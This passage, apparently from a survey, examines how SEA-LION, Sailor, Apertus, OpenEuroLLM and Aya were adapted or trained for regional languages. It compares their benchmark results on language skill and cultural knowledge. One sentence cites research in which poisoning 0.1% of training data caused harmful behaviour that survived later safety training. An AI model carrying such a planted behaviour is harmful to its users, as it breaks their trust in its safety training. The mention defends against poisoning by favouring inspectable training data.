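Ng, Nguyen and colleagues built SEA-LION version 3 on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 (*SEA-LION*, 2025). They chose Gemma because it scored best on multilingual tests, and Llama to show that their method also works on a weaker model. Version 4 used Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. According to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), Qwen3 already covered 119 languages and dialects, and Alibaba Cloud gave technical support. Version 4.8, from September 2026, uses NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* (AI Singapore, 2026) credits the result to both organisations. Partnerships may therefore have influenced the choice of base models as much as test scores did.

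Both generations of Sailor started from Qwen models, Qwen1.5 for *Sailor* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and Qwen2.5 for *Sailor2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The figures for SEA-LION v4 below come from *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026).

| Adapted model | Base model | Tokens of further training |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3 | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | 200 billion |
| SEA-LION v4 | Gemma 3 27B | about 500 billion |
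| SEA-LION v4 | Qwen3 32B | about 100 billion |
| SEA-LION v4.8 | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 150 billion |
| SEA-LION v4.8 | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 33.5 billion |
| Sailor2 | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 7B and 14B) | 500 billion |

### Continued pretraining and forgetting

The developer first collects regional text, removes duplicates and junk, and decides how much of each language to use. Ng and colleagues tested several mixtures, using 10 billion tokens for each, and chose 55% Southeast Asian languages (including Chinese), 25% English and 20% code.

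The model then learns to predict this text, as in ordinary pretraining. For Sailor2, this training had two stages. The first used 450 billion tokens in nine languages, including English and Chinese. The second used about 60 billion tokens of higher-quality text, adjusted the parameters a tenth as much at each step, and added six languages with little available text, such as Lao and Javanese.

The parameters that change to fit Thai text also hold what the model learned from English, so training on Thai alone can damage its English. Developers prevent this with replay, which means mixing in text like that used in the original training. If *r* is the share of replayed text, each adjustment tries to reduce

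error = (1 − *r*) × error on new text + *r* × error on old text

When *r* is zero, the error on old text can rise without limit. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which even 5% replay helped a lot, and they use the 25% it recommends. About a fifth of Sailor2's training text was English and Chinese replay. Dou and colleagues also added new layers to Qwen before training, so that the model could store regional knowledge there and overwrite less of what it had already learned.

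Replaying English text during further training did not preserve all of the starting model's abilities in SEA-LION v3. Ng and colleagues credit the English text with limiting the damage, but they compare their Llama version with Meta's base model rather than the post-trained model they started from. Compared with the post-trained model, the score on MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) fell only from 29.4 to 27.6, but the score for following English instructions fell from 77.0 to 16.6. Their own post-training later raised the instruction-following score to 80.4.

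### What the tokenizer does to Thai and Burmese

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers choose that vocabulary from the text they have, so a common English word is usually a single token, while a Burmese word may break into single characters or even parts of characters. Nguyen and colleagues used the tokenizer of OLMo 2, a mainly English model, to count the tokens in a large collection of translated sentence pairs. Dividing their totals by the number of pairs gives these averages.

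| Language | Tokens per sentence | Same sentences in English |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 31 | 27 |
| Thai | 55 | 21 |
| Tamil | 87 | 16 |
| Burmese | 120 | 20 |

A billion tokens of Burmese therefore contain about a sixth as many sentences as a billion tokens of English. Burmese also takes more computation to process, and less of it fits into a prompt. Nemotron 3 has the same problem with Khmer, Lao and Tamil, for which its tokenizer needs about five times as many tokens as the tokenizer in earlier SEA-LION models. AI Singapore kept the Nemotron tokenizer because a new vocabulary would have meant changing the parameters tied to the old one. It warns that more text in these languages may bring diminishing returns.

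### Native, translated and synthetic text

Most of Sailor2's regional text came from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, along with public PDFs, film subtitles and other translations. After cleaning it, Dou and colleagues had 475 billion tokens of Vietnamese but only 0.3 billion of Javanese. In the first stage of training, they used about a fifth of the Vietnamese and repeated text in languages that had less of it, which raised Burmese from 6.5 billion tokens to 23.5 billion. Vietnamese, Indonesian and Thai still made up more than 80% of the regional text in that stage.

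Dou and colleagues used translated text even to filter the native text. To find good pages for the second stage, they trained a classifier for each language, using machine-translated English documents as examples of good text and random web pages as examples of poor text. They kept the top 20% of pages. This filter may well score pages that resemble translated English textbooks higher than a village website about a local festival, but they do not report testing for this.

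SEA-LION v3 also relied on Common Crawl for regional text, along with Wikipedia and other public sources. Version 4.8 moved away from ordinary web pages. Its training mixture gives the most weight to instruction data in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese, and adds reasoning problems, code and sentences paired with their English translations. This mixture may help a model learn to work in Tamil, but it probably contains fewer obscure local facts than a broad crawl.

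### What post-training adds

Both teams turned their retrained models into assistants by training them on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. People in the region wrote only a minority of these examples. GPT-4o translated an English collection for Sailor2, and Gemma and Qwen models, writing in regional languages, produced about 5 million of SEA-LION v3's 7.3 million second-stage examples. Native speakers wrote some of the rest.

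Ng and colleagues also merged models, combining the parameters of several versions with the same architecture. This restored abilities that earlier training had weakened. For version 4.8, AI Singapore used distillation. The model being trained generates an answer, and its predictions at each token are adjusted towards those of a much larger Nemotron model with 550 billion parameters. The smaller model may also learn the larger model's errors, such as a mistake about a Burmese custom.

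### Scores before and after

Most of the before-and-after scores come from SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own test. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) divides the test into standard language tasks, chat and instruction following, grammar, culture, and safety. The table uses Ng and colleagues' results for post-trained models in Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Each figure is a plain average of the published scores, and Tamil counts only towards the language tasks.

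| Base → adapted model | Language tasks | Following instructions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → SEA-LION v3 | 40.9 → 55.4 | 71.8 → 82.2 | 56.1 → 65.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B → SEA-LION v3 | 58.4 → 62.3 | 79.2 → 87.0 | 70.2 → 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Sailor2 8B | 47.1 → 42.7 | 72.5 → 45.1 | 67.1 → 70.2 |

The weaker Llama gained much more than Gemma. Ng and colleagues report a larger gain for Gemma, from 55.3 to 69.4 overall, but 55.3 is lower than nine of Gemma's ten scores in the same table, so they probably calculated the two averages differently.

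Sailor2 did worse than Qwen2.5 at everything except conversation, though the test is a competitor's and includes Tamil, which Sailor2 was not trained on. Its developers report better results on their own chat test, SEA-WildBench. They cut the 20B model down to 14B, the size of the Qwen model it came from, which makes the comparison fairer. The extra training evidently helped most in the languages where Qwen was weakest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 14B Sailor2 scored 0.47 in Lao, up from Qwen's 0.12, and 0.46 in Khmer, up from 0.21, but 0.34 in Vietnamese, down from 0.40.

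None of SEA-LION v3's gains in the table are on tests of culture. In 2025, the culture part of SEA-HELM consisted of KALAHI, a set of 150 prompts about everyday situations in the Philippines, and Ng and colleagues did not test Filipino.

### Culture scores in 2026

The 2026 version of SEA-HELM tests culture in all seven of its languages, mainly with SEA-NLI, which tests knowledge of how local things and customs relate. It reports general knowledge separately, partly with Global MMLU Lite, whose culturally sensitive questions are mostly about the United States. On a scale where random guessing scores zero, SEA-LION version 4.8 raised Nemotron 3 Nano's overall score from 46.9 to 51.6 and Nemotron 3 Super's from 49.3 to 63.4. Burmese and Tamil account for about 60% of Super's gain.

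The tables in *SEA-LION-v4.8* contradict each other, so the scores for individual tasks need care. A language's overall score should be the average of its task scores, as it is in Burmese. In Thai, the task scores listed for the larger SEA-LION average 62.60, which is the overall score listed for the smaller one. In Filipino, they average 66.92, which is the overall score listed for the unadapted Nemotron 3 Super. Some rows must have the wrong labels. The table below includes only cases where the two sets of scores are compatible.

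| Model and language | Culture, before → after | Language understanding, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 30B, Burmese | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| 30B, Tamil | 10.2 → 3.3 | 19.4 → 75.3 |
| 30B, Filipino | 52.2 → 65.4 | 58.3 → 62.8 |
| 120B, Burmese | 0.0 → 37.7 | 2.3 → 43.5 |
| 120B, Tamil | 18.8 → 47.5 | 17.9 → 80.0 |

The smaller model became far better at understanding Tamil but no better on Tamil culture, so a large gain in language does not guarantee a gain in cultural knowledge. The larger model improved on both, although it received less than a quarter as much new text. It may already have known more about Tamil culture and become able to use that knowledge once its Tamil improved. It may also have learned more from each example.

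The Filipino result is even harder to attribute to regional text, because the continued pretraining included no Filipino data. The post-training did include some. But AI Singapore also merged the finished 30B model with another NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which scored 64.3 on Filipino culture by itself, so the merge alone could explain the gain.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* compares its models only with NVIDIA's, so it does not show how they perform against current closed models. Dou and colleagues report that Sailor2 20B won half of its comparisons with GPT-4o across Southeast Asian languages, but GPT-4o dates from 2024.

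### MyCulture: what happens when the options disappear

*MyCulture* (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025) is a test developed outside both projects. The team, at Universiti Malaya, wrote 1,326 questions in Malay about Malaysian arts, clothing, customs, entertainment, food and religion, each in two forms. One question gives four statements about traditional food, including that cooks often prepare rendang (a slow-cooked meat dish) for festivals and that satay comes from Thailand. In the closed form, the model picks one of four combinations, such as "I and III". In the open-ended form, it has to list every true statement itself. In other questions, the model has to put events in order or match items, such as costumes and states.

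The open-ended form is not fully open, since the model still sees the statements, but it is much harder to guess. If at least one of the four statements is true, there are 15 possible combinations of true statements, so a random answer is right 6.7% of the time instead of 25%.

Hew and colleagues also ran the open-ended questions with a required output format, shown in the last column.

| Model | Closed form (%) | Open-ended (%) | Open-ended, required format (%) |
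|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 38.4 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.0 | 33.9 | 37.4 |
| MaLLaM Small | 61.5 | 19.5 | 38.3 |
| MaLLaM Tiny | 61.4 | 18.7 | 38.2 |
| **Open-weight** | | | |
| SEA-LION v3 70B | 64.2 | 37.9 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 62.9 | 37.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.3 | 31.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.0 | 31.7 | 28.0 |
| SEA-LION v3 8B | 47.1 | 22.4 | 26.9 |

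All 14 models scored at least 17 points lower on the open-ended form. Guessing explains only part of the gap. The chance correction lowers GPT-4o's closed-form score from 67.9% to 57%, which is still 19 points above its open-ended score. Partial knowledge probably explains much of the rest. A model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get all four right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), but one or two correct judgements may be enough to eliminate the wrong options in the closed form.

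MaLLaM, from the Malaysian company Mesolitica, matched DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Scout in the closed form. Hew and colleagues take this as evidence that a model made for Malaysia can compete with much larger ones. That is plausible, but they give no parameter count for MaLLaM, which they class as a closed model. Many of the errors behind its fall to 19% must have come from how it wrote its answers rather than from a lack of knowledge, because the required format doubled the score. DeepSeek, by contrast, often failed to produce that format.

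SEA-LION 70B scored highest among the open models on the open-ended questions, but its 0.7-point lead over DeepSeek could easily be chance. With the required format, it scored 2 points higher than GPT-4o. Hew and colleagues did not test the Llama model it was built on, so it is unclear how much of its performance is due to regional training.

The open-ended questions may also have a flaw. In the published matching and ordering examples, the correct answer keeps the items in the order given. If this is common in the full test, a model could do well by leaving the order unchanged.

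### Testing native text against translations

SEA-LION and Sailor2 changed many things at once, so it is unclear from their scores which kind of text helped. In a controlled comparison, Nguyen and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo 2 7B on 34.7 billion tokens each, a quarter of them replayed. One version got native text in ten languages, and the other got English sentences paired with translations. For a third version, they replaced the translations with unrelated native text.

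The translation scores below use BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. XCOPA tests everyday reasoning about causes and effects.

| New training text | From English (BLEU) | Into English (BLEU) | XCOPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native text | 24.2 | 30.2 | 70.3 |
| Translated pairs | 31.1 | 38.0 | 70.2 |
| English with unrelated native text | 22.0 | 23.2 | 69.8 |

Translated pairs were clearly better for learning to translate but made no real difference to reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such pairs are the most effective way to extend a model to new languages. Their model, OpenSeal, cost less than $12,000 to train and translated about as well as Sailor2 or better.

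This is good evidence about language, but the experiment did not test local knowledge, and XCOPA is a translated test. The Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues suggests that the result could differ for local facts, since deleting the Persian sentences about a subject removed most of what the training had added. A developer could check this by running the three versions on MyCulture or on INCLUDE-2.0's region-embedded questions.

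### Newer general models and inherited problems

An adapted model can quickly fall behind general models. On the local exam questions in *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025), SEA-LION v2, built on Llama 3 8B, scored 51.6%, slightly below the newer Llama 3.1 8B at 52.3% and far below Gemma 2 9B at 62.4%. The first Sailor scored 48.5%, compared with 57.8% for Qwen2 7B. In *SailCompass*, Guo, Dou and colleagues (2024), some of whom had also worked on Sailor, still found regional models ahead of general ones, but by less than before. In MyCulture, the general Qwen3 8B beat SEA-LION v3 8B by 9 points on the open-ended questions.

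AI Singapore has responded by adapting the newer models too. It can reuse its text and tests each time, and continued pretraining of the 30B Nemotron took less than five days on 32 processors. Its backers also say that SEA-LION has a different purpose. *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025) describes it as a regionally grounded base model that does not compete on global leaderboards. In GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, AI Singapore's Mark Pereira says that it will not suit every task and may work alongside other models. This defence is reasonable if SEA-LION has better regional knowledge than the alternatives, so the weak evidence on its cultural knowledge matters.

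AI Singapore both trains SEA-LION and runs SEA-HELM, so it could unintentionally favour its own models, for example by training on the kinds of tasks SEA-HELM tests. Susanto and colleagues point to safeguards such as a public leaderboard and involving native speakers at every stage. These make errors easier to find, but results from outsiders such as Hew and colleagues are more convincing.

Adaptation also leaves much of the base model in place. Google, Meta and Alibaba do not fully disclose their models' training data, so AI Singapore cannot check it for errors or slanted accounts of the region. Nguyen and colleagues also warn of deliberate tampering, citing research in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data caused harmful behaviour that persisted after later safety training. They built OpenSeal on OLMo 2 because anyone can inspect OLMo 2's training data.

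## Apertus and OpenEuroLLM: open models trained from the start on many languages

A team can train a new model on many languages from the start, rather than adapt an existing one, and publish the data. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, did this with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. In September 2025 they released Apertus in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Like OLMo, it is open-source in the strict sense, since the team also published its code, data scripts and intermediate versions.

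### What went into Apertus

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes open models pretrained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was non-English, compared with about 8% for Llama 3. Post-training covered 149 languages, including Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages.

Most of the non-English text came from FineWeb-2. The team kept the languages in the proportions in which they occur on the web, so a few large ones dominate. For 20 of the largest, a classifier selected the most "structured and knowledge-rich" pages, at first the top third. To keep the proportions unchanged, the team then used only a random third of the text in each remaining language, although those languages had the least text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that covers only 34 European languages. Its developers instead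 sampled the smaller languages more heavily and alternated during training between equal shares for all languages and their natural proportions.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also went further than most model developers in honouring opt-outs when they built Apertus. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers to stay away, but dataset builders usually apply these rules only at the time of the crawl, if at all. The Apertus team checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the largest English and non-English sites, up to a million of each. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they deleted its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text. Sites with no available file stayed in. The loss is small on average, but it could be much larger for local news if newspapers block crawlers more often than other sites do.

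### Scores on cultural tests

The table gives the team's own results for base models. The INCLUDE scores are from the original 44-language version. CulturalBench has English questions about 45 countries, BLEnD covers everyday life in 16 countries, and SwitzerlandQA is the team's test of knowledge about Switzerland in English and the four national languages.

| Base model | INCLUDE (%) | CulturalBench (%) | BLEnD (%) | SwitzerlandQA (%) |
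|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-source** | | | | |
| Apertus 8B | 54.8 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 62.1 |
| Apertus 70B | 57.0 | 58.1 | 75.0 | 60.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 50.6 | 74.8 | 79.4 | 62.4 |
| **Open-weight** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.1 | 62.3 | 82.4 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.7 | 76.8 | 83.4 | 72.7 |

Both Apertus models beat every other open-source model on INCLUDE, where broad language coverage should help most. OLMo 2 did better on the other three tests, though it is mainly an English model. On SwitzerlandQA, Alibaba's Qwen beat the larger Apertus model by 12.5 points, so training on 1,811 languages evidently did not give Apertus an advantage on questions about its home country. An appendix to the technical report lists possible Swiss sources that the team had not yet used in pretraining.

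After post-training, Apertus 70B scored 67.2% on SwitzerlandQA, ahead of the post-trained OLMo 2 32B at 62.2%. On CulturalBench the two were almost level, with Apertus at 74.2% and OLMo 2 at 74.5%. Missing knowledge therefore probably does not explain all of the base model's 17-point deficit on CulturalBench.

### TriviaRoomQA: quiz questions in six languages

The results of an independent test are more favourable. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, built TriviaRoomQA from questions on OpenQuizzDB, a free quiz site. It has 3,300 four-option questions in each of six languages (English, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch) and another 5,340 only in French. They tested 30 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and scored them by the probabilities they gave the answer options rather than by written answers.

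Apertus 70B averaged 62% over the six languages, 2 points above Llama 3.1 70B and close behind the leader, Cohere's Aya Expanse 32B. Apertus 8B scored 58% in French, while Lucie 7B and Gaperon 8B, two models with a particular focus on French, scored 47% and 49%. In German, Apertus 8B scored 55%, against 46% for LLaMmlein 7B, a model trained only on German. Training on many languages therefore did no visible harm in these comparisons. But Apertus trained on more than 10 trillion tokens and the three specialists trained on fewer, so the total amount of training may matter more than the number of languages. All six languages also have plenty of text online, and the result may not hold for languages with less.

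The models did well on questions about history and geography and poorly on those about music, films, celebrities and news. All 30 gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, in India, but only four identified the pin that Katniss receives in *The Hunger Games*. Many of the questions, like the one about Katniss, test general popular culture rather than local European knowledge, so a high score is only modest evidence of knowledge about France or Italy.

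Mosolova and Seddah also tested five French speakers on the models' six easiest and six hardest topics. On the hard topics, the speakers' scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models scored close to chance even on beginner questions. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense if the models saw too little text about those topics to learn even the basics.

### Why Apertus did so badly on INCLUDE-2.0

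The post-trained Apertus 70B averaged only 38.5% on *INCLUDE-2.0* in the original languages. (The Apertus technical report gives the base model the same score on "INCLUDE V2", but that is a different set, with 45 languages.) Missing cultural knowledge cannot be the main reason for the low score, because Apertus got only 41.4% of the region-agnostic questions right. It trailed Llama 3.1 70B by 15.3 points on those questions and by 13.1 on region-embedded ones. Weak command of small languages is not enough to explain the score either, since Apertus got only 50.6% on the region-agnostic questions in English, while Llama got 66.8%.

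A lack of training compute is also unlikely. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

which gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴, for Apertus 70B. Mosolova and Seddah list Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 alongside Apertus among the models trained on more than 12 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 70B is the same size and must have used a similar amount of computation. Gemma 3 27B has well under half as many parameters and scored 59.9%.

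The answer format is a better supported explanation. On tests scored by comparing probabilities, the base version of Apertus 70B trailed Llama's by 7.1 points on the original INCLUDE and 5.2 on INCLUDE V2, and was slightly ahead on TriviaRoomQA. On INCLUDE-2.0, which required a written answer, the gap was 16 points. These tests used different questions and partly different versions of the models, but such a large increase suggests that Apertus 70B knows more than its INCLUDE-2.0 score implies.

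Post-training could explain Apertus's INCLUDE-2.0 score. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow checkable English instructions, Apertus 70B scored 75.2%, compared with 90.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suggest that one reason for Apertus's weakness in mathematics and coding is that, unlike most competing models, it had not gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Nobody has tested whether this also explains the INCLUDE-2.0 score. Turning on the model's reasoning mode raised its accuracy on the three regional question types only from 38.3% to 39.6%.

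Format can't fully explain the results, though. Apertus 70B beat the 8B model by just 0.5 points on INCLUDE-2.0, while Llama gained 19.8 points from a similar increase in size. The pattern was the same on the original INCLUDE when graders compared probabilities, with Apertus gaining 2.2 points from its larger size and Llama gaining 15.3. Something in the training of the larger Apertus seems to have gone less well than it should have. The technical report also notes the small difference but does not identify the cause.

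Probability scoring has its own biases. Qwen3.5 27B beat Apertus 70B by almost 20 points on INCLUDE-2.0 but scored 50% on TriviaRoomQA in English, 13 points behind Apertus. Mosolova and Seddah ran their main test without the chat format that assistants learn in post-training, which may have hurt some models more than others. Scoring the same INCLUDE-2.0 questions both ways would help to separate what a model knows from how well it answers, and anyone can do this when the weights are open.

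The model has also moved on. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announces Apertus 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, with reasoning and better instruction following. Version 2.0 is due in 2027, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

### Dialogue games in the EU's official languages

Better instruction following was still not enough for the small version of Apertus 1.5 in a study from August 2026. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the EU. In one game, a model describes a word without using a list of forbidden ones. In another, two players negotiate how to divide a set of items. Copies of the same model play each other, and a program enforces the rules and keeps score:

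game score = share of games completed × average quality of the completed games

Even in English, Apertus 1.5 8B broke the rules or the required format in almost half its games. It completed the other 53.4% with an average quality of 40.1, for a combined score of 21.4. GPT-5.4 completed 98.1% of its English games with an average quality of 93.6, for a combined score of 91.8.

| Model | English | Greek | Maltese | Irish | Average, 30 languages |
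|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 84.9 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 75.5 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 78.9 |
| **Open-weight** | | | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 69.9 | 45.4 | 40.5 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 63.1 | 64.3 | 37.8 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 50.6 | 47.6 | 34.2 | 16.9 | 50.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.6 | 34.7 | 12.3 | 19.3 | 40.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 21.4 | 19.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 16.0 |

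Both closed models beat all seven open ones in every official EU language. The weaker closed model's lead over the best open one ranged from 5.6 points in Greek to 35.8 in Irish. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, finished behind Gemma 4 26B, so size does not explain the order of the open models.

The study measures how well models use a language. It provides little evidence about whether they lack local facts, since a model can play a word game well in Maltese without knowing anything about Maltese law. The results do show that weak language skills remain a serious problem for open models in the EU's smallest languages.

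Hakimov and colleagues then compared the scores with the amount of text in two public web collections, which together hold about 35 trillion words of English but under 2 billion each of Irish and Maltese. The rank correlation between amount of text and score was 0.72 for the open models, but 0.03 and 0.06 for the two closed models. They conclude that equal performance across languages is possible, but not with public crawls alone.

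The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second, though plausible, is harder to establish because OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data. They may have licensed or synthetic text in Irish, or their models may transfer more from English. GPT-5.4 also scored around 90 in most languages, which leaves little variation for text volume to explain. Its lowest score was 74.1 in Romanian, a much larger language than Maltese. A fault in the game files seems a more likely cause than poor Romanian, since language models translated the files and native speakers checked only six languages. DeepSeek's Maltese score was almost equal to its English one, which is another reason for caution about the limits of open models, although each model played only one set of games per language.

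The study also provides little evidence about models built for Europe. To save time and money, Hakimov and colleagues left out the EU-funded EuroLLM, Teuken and Salamandra, and tested only the small version of Apertus.

### How far OpenEuroLLM has come

OpenEuroLLM is the largest attempt to repeat the Apertus approach for the EU. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, which involves 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres (OpenEuroLLM, 2026). EuroLLM is a separate project that covers the 24 official EU languages and 11 others, according to the University of Edinburgh's announcement of the EuroLLM model with 22 billion parameters.

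By December 2026, the OpenEuroLLM website presented a 9-billion-parameter model called Prelude, a synthetic-data effort called MultiSynt and a 32-billion-parameter training run. The project has published its training code and a catalogue of its data. Its aims include preserving cultural diversity, but its stated evaluation goals are coverage of the official languages, safety and compliance with EU rules. These goals do not explicitly include knowledge of local customs or institutions.

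That omission matters because of the synthetic data. Text that a model writes or translates can multiply the small supply of Maltese or Irish text, and it may well improve a model's grammar. But if the source material is English, it will contain few facts about local subjects such as a Maltese parish feast. As with OpenSeal, testing the model on region-embedded questions before and after training on the new text would show whether that text improves more than fluency.

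Slator reports that the European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA in July 2026 to build another open-source model for all 24 languages. The Commission has also released its own model under a permissive licence, though only legal entities based in the EU can obtain it.

### Using open data to find what is missing

For a Swiss hospital that needs good answers now, Apertus is hard to recommend over a stronger open-weight model given the right documents. Its main advantage is that researchers can investigate its failures. In a simple example of this kind of investigation, Mosolova and Seddah searched the 6-trillion-token training text of OLMo 3 for keywords from their quiz topics and found that 21% of the topics appeared fewer than 100,000 times. They also found only 214 mentions of OpenQuizzDB in FineWeb-2, which makes it less likely that models had memorised the quiz.

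With Apertus, a researcher could take the Ghanaian questions that almost every model fails on INCLUDE-2.0 and search the training text for passages that contain the answers. If there are none, the researcher could search the unfiltered FineWeb-2, because the opt-out rules, filters or random sampling may have removed them. If the passages are there, changing how the training text is selected might be enough. If the training text already contains the passages, collecting more would probably do little, and intermediate versions of the model could show whether it ever learned the facts.

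This work is slow because a keyword count misses alternative spellings and can't tell whether a page states the fact or only mentions the name. Documentation can also be hard to use. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside review of the model's public training-data summary, scored the summary's general information at about 82 for completeness but only 48 for clarity.

One defender of Apertus told Swissinfo that it is a foundation for others to adapt, not a rival to ChatGPT. Those developers could search the training text to learn whether better post-training, which is fairly cheap, might be enough.

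## Aya, CARE and Community Alignment: answers written and judged by people from many cultures

People can shape a model's answers during post-training by writing example answers for it to imitate and by choosing which of several answers it should favour. In both cases, the result depends on who those people are.

### How a narrow pool of people affects a model

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One reply might offer support from the user's faith, and another might say that healing takes time. If everyone who compares these replies prefers the second, the model learns to leave religion out. It may well do the same in Hindi or Portuguese, so it could write perfect Hindi and still reflect assumptions that are foreign to Hindi speakers.

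*Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found this combination in six models made for Indian languages, which matched Indian values and practices no better than global models did, and sometimes worse. The study attributes this mainly to the Western slant of web text and the use of translated local data, so a narrow pool of annotators is probably only part of the cause.

Much post-training data has little to do with culture. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used Command A, a Cohere model, to tag 5.6 million texts and prompts from public datasets.

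| Dataset | Used for | Tagged as cultural (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | pretraining | 65.0 |
| Dolci Instruct | example answers | 12.1 |
| UltraFeedback | preferences | 17.9 |
| OpenThoughts | reasoning | 0.8 |
| Aya Dataset | example answers | 68.0 |
| PRISM | preferences | 50.3 |

Volunteers and paid participants from many countries supplied the prompts for the last two datasets, which are far smaller than CulturaX and Dolci Instruct. The cultural tags are rough. When three people labelled a sample, their agreement on what counts as cultural ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

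### Who wrote the Aya Dataset

Cohere's research arm ran Aya as a year-long volunteer project. In *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report 2,997 registered contributors in 119 countries and 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. The contributors wrote 138,844 of these pairs from scratch. Another 43,641 are edited versions of other contributors' work, and the remaining 21,629 are corrected examples from older datasets, many of them machine-translated. The prompts include a question in Igbo about how Igbo people celebrate the new yam festival and one in Persian about how many nests there are in the pigeon tower at Meybod (4,000).

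The larger Aya Collection has 513 million examples in 114 languages, about 2,500 times as many as the Aya Dataset. Nearly all the examples from outside the Aya Dataset are either machine translations or older data that the team fitted into templates written by fluent speakers.

Contributions to the Aya Dataset were uneven. Malagasy has 14,597 examples and Kurdish has 79. The median language had 15 contributors, but in 12 languages five people or fewer wrote all the examples, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did. One person's mistakes or odd habits can therefore affect much of a language's data. One contributor submitted 3,684 examples in English, Somali and Arabic, at least some of which were a piece of text and its continuation instead of a question and an answer.

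The project gave contributors points on a public leaderboard. Halfway through, it added a quality score, with guidelines that encouraged them to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and answers became longer. Longer answers probably help a model write natural Yoruba, but they don't necessarily contain more local knowledge.

It is also unclear how much of the dataset is about culture. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) reviewed three of the dataset's languages by hand and kept 27% of the Chinese examples, 18% of the Japanese and only 3% of the Arabic as culturally relevant. Sahu and colleagues' figure of 68% covers all the languages and uses a much looser definition, counting any prompt that mentions a holiday, a dish or another item tied to a culture.

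### From Aya to Tiny Aya

*Aya Model* (2024) describes the first model trained on this material, which covered 101 languages. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026), the team concluded that so many languages were hurting performance, and limited the next model to 23. Its successor, Aya Expanse, also covers 23, according to Cohere's *Aya Family of Models*. (Cohere Labs' *Unlocking AI's potential, one language at a time* says 101, probably by confusion with the first model.)

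Tiny Aya (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) went back up to 70 languages with only 3.35 billion parameters, and a compressed version runs on a phone. It relied heavily on other models for its example answers. The team translated prompts into languages that lacked them. For part of the data, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Command A each wrote an answer, and Command A combined the best parts. Language models also rewrote some prompts with local references, much as in *The Art of Asking*. Preference training was minimal and mostly taught the model its name, its list of languages and safe behaviour. Despite the Aya name, the model is therefore a poor test of whether involving people from many cultures makes a model better.

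It did improve how a small model writes. The table compares the general version, Tiny Aya Global, with two slightly larger open models. GPT-4.1 graded the open-ended answers, and the translation score measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Model | Open-ended answers | Translation | Original INCLUDE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 86.9 | 46.0 | 45.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.6 | 41.9 | 48.9 |
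| Qwen3.5 4B | 81.1 | 40.1 | 56.9 |

Tiny Aya wrote and translated better than both, but did worse on local exam questions.

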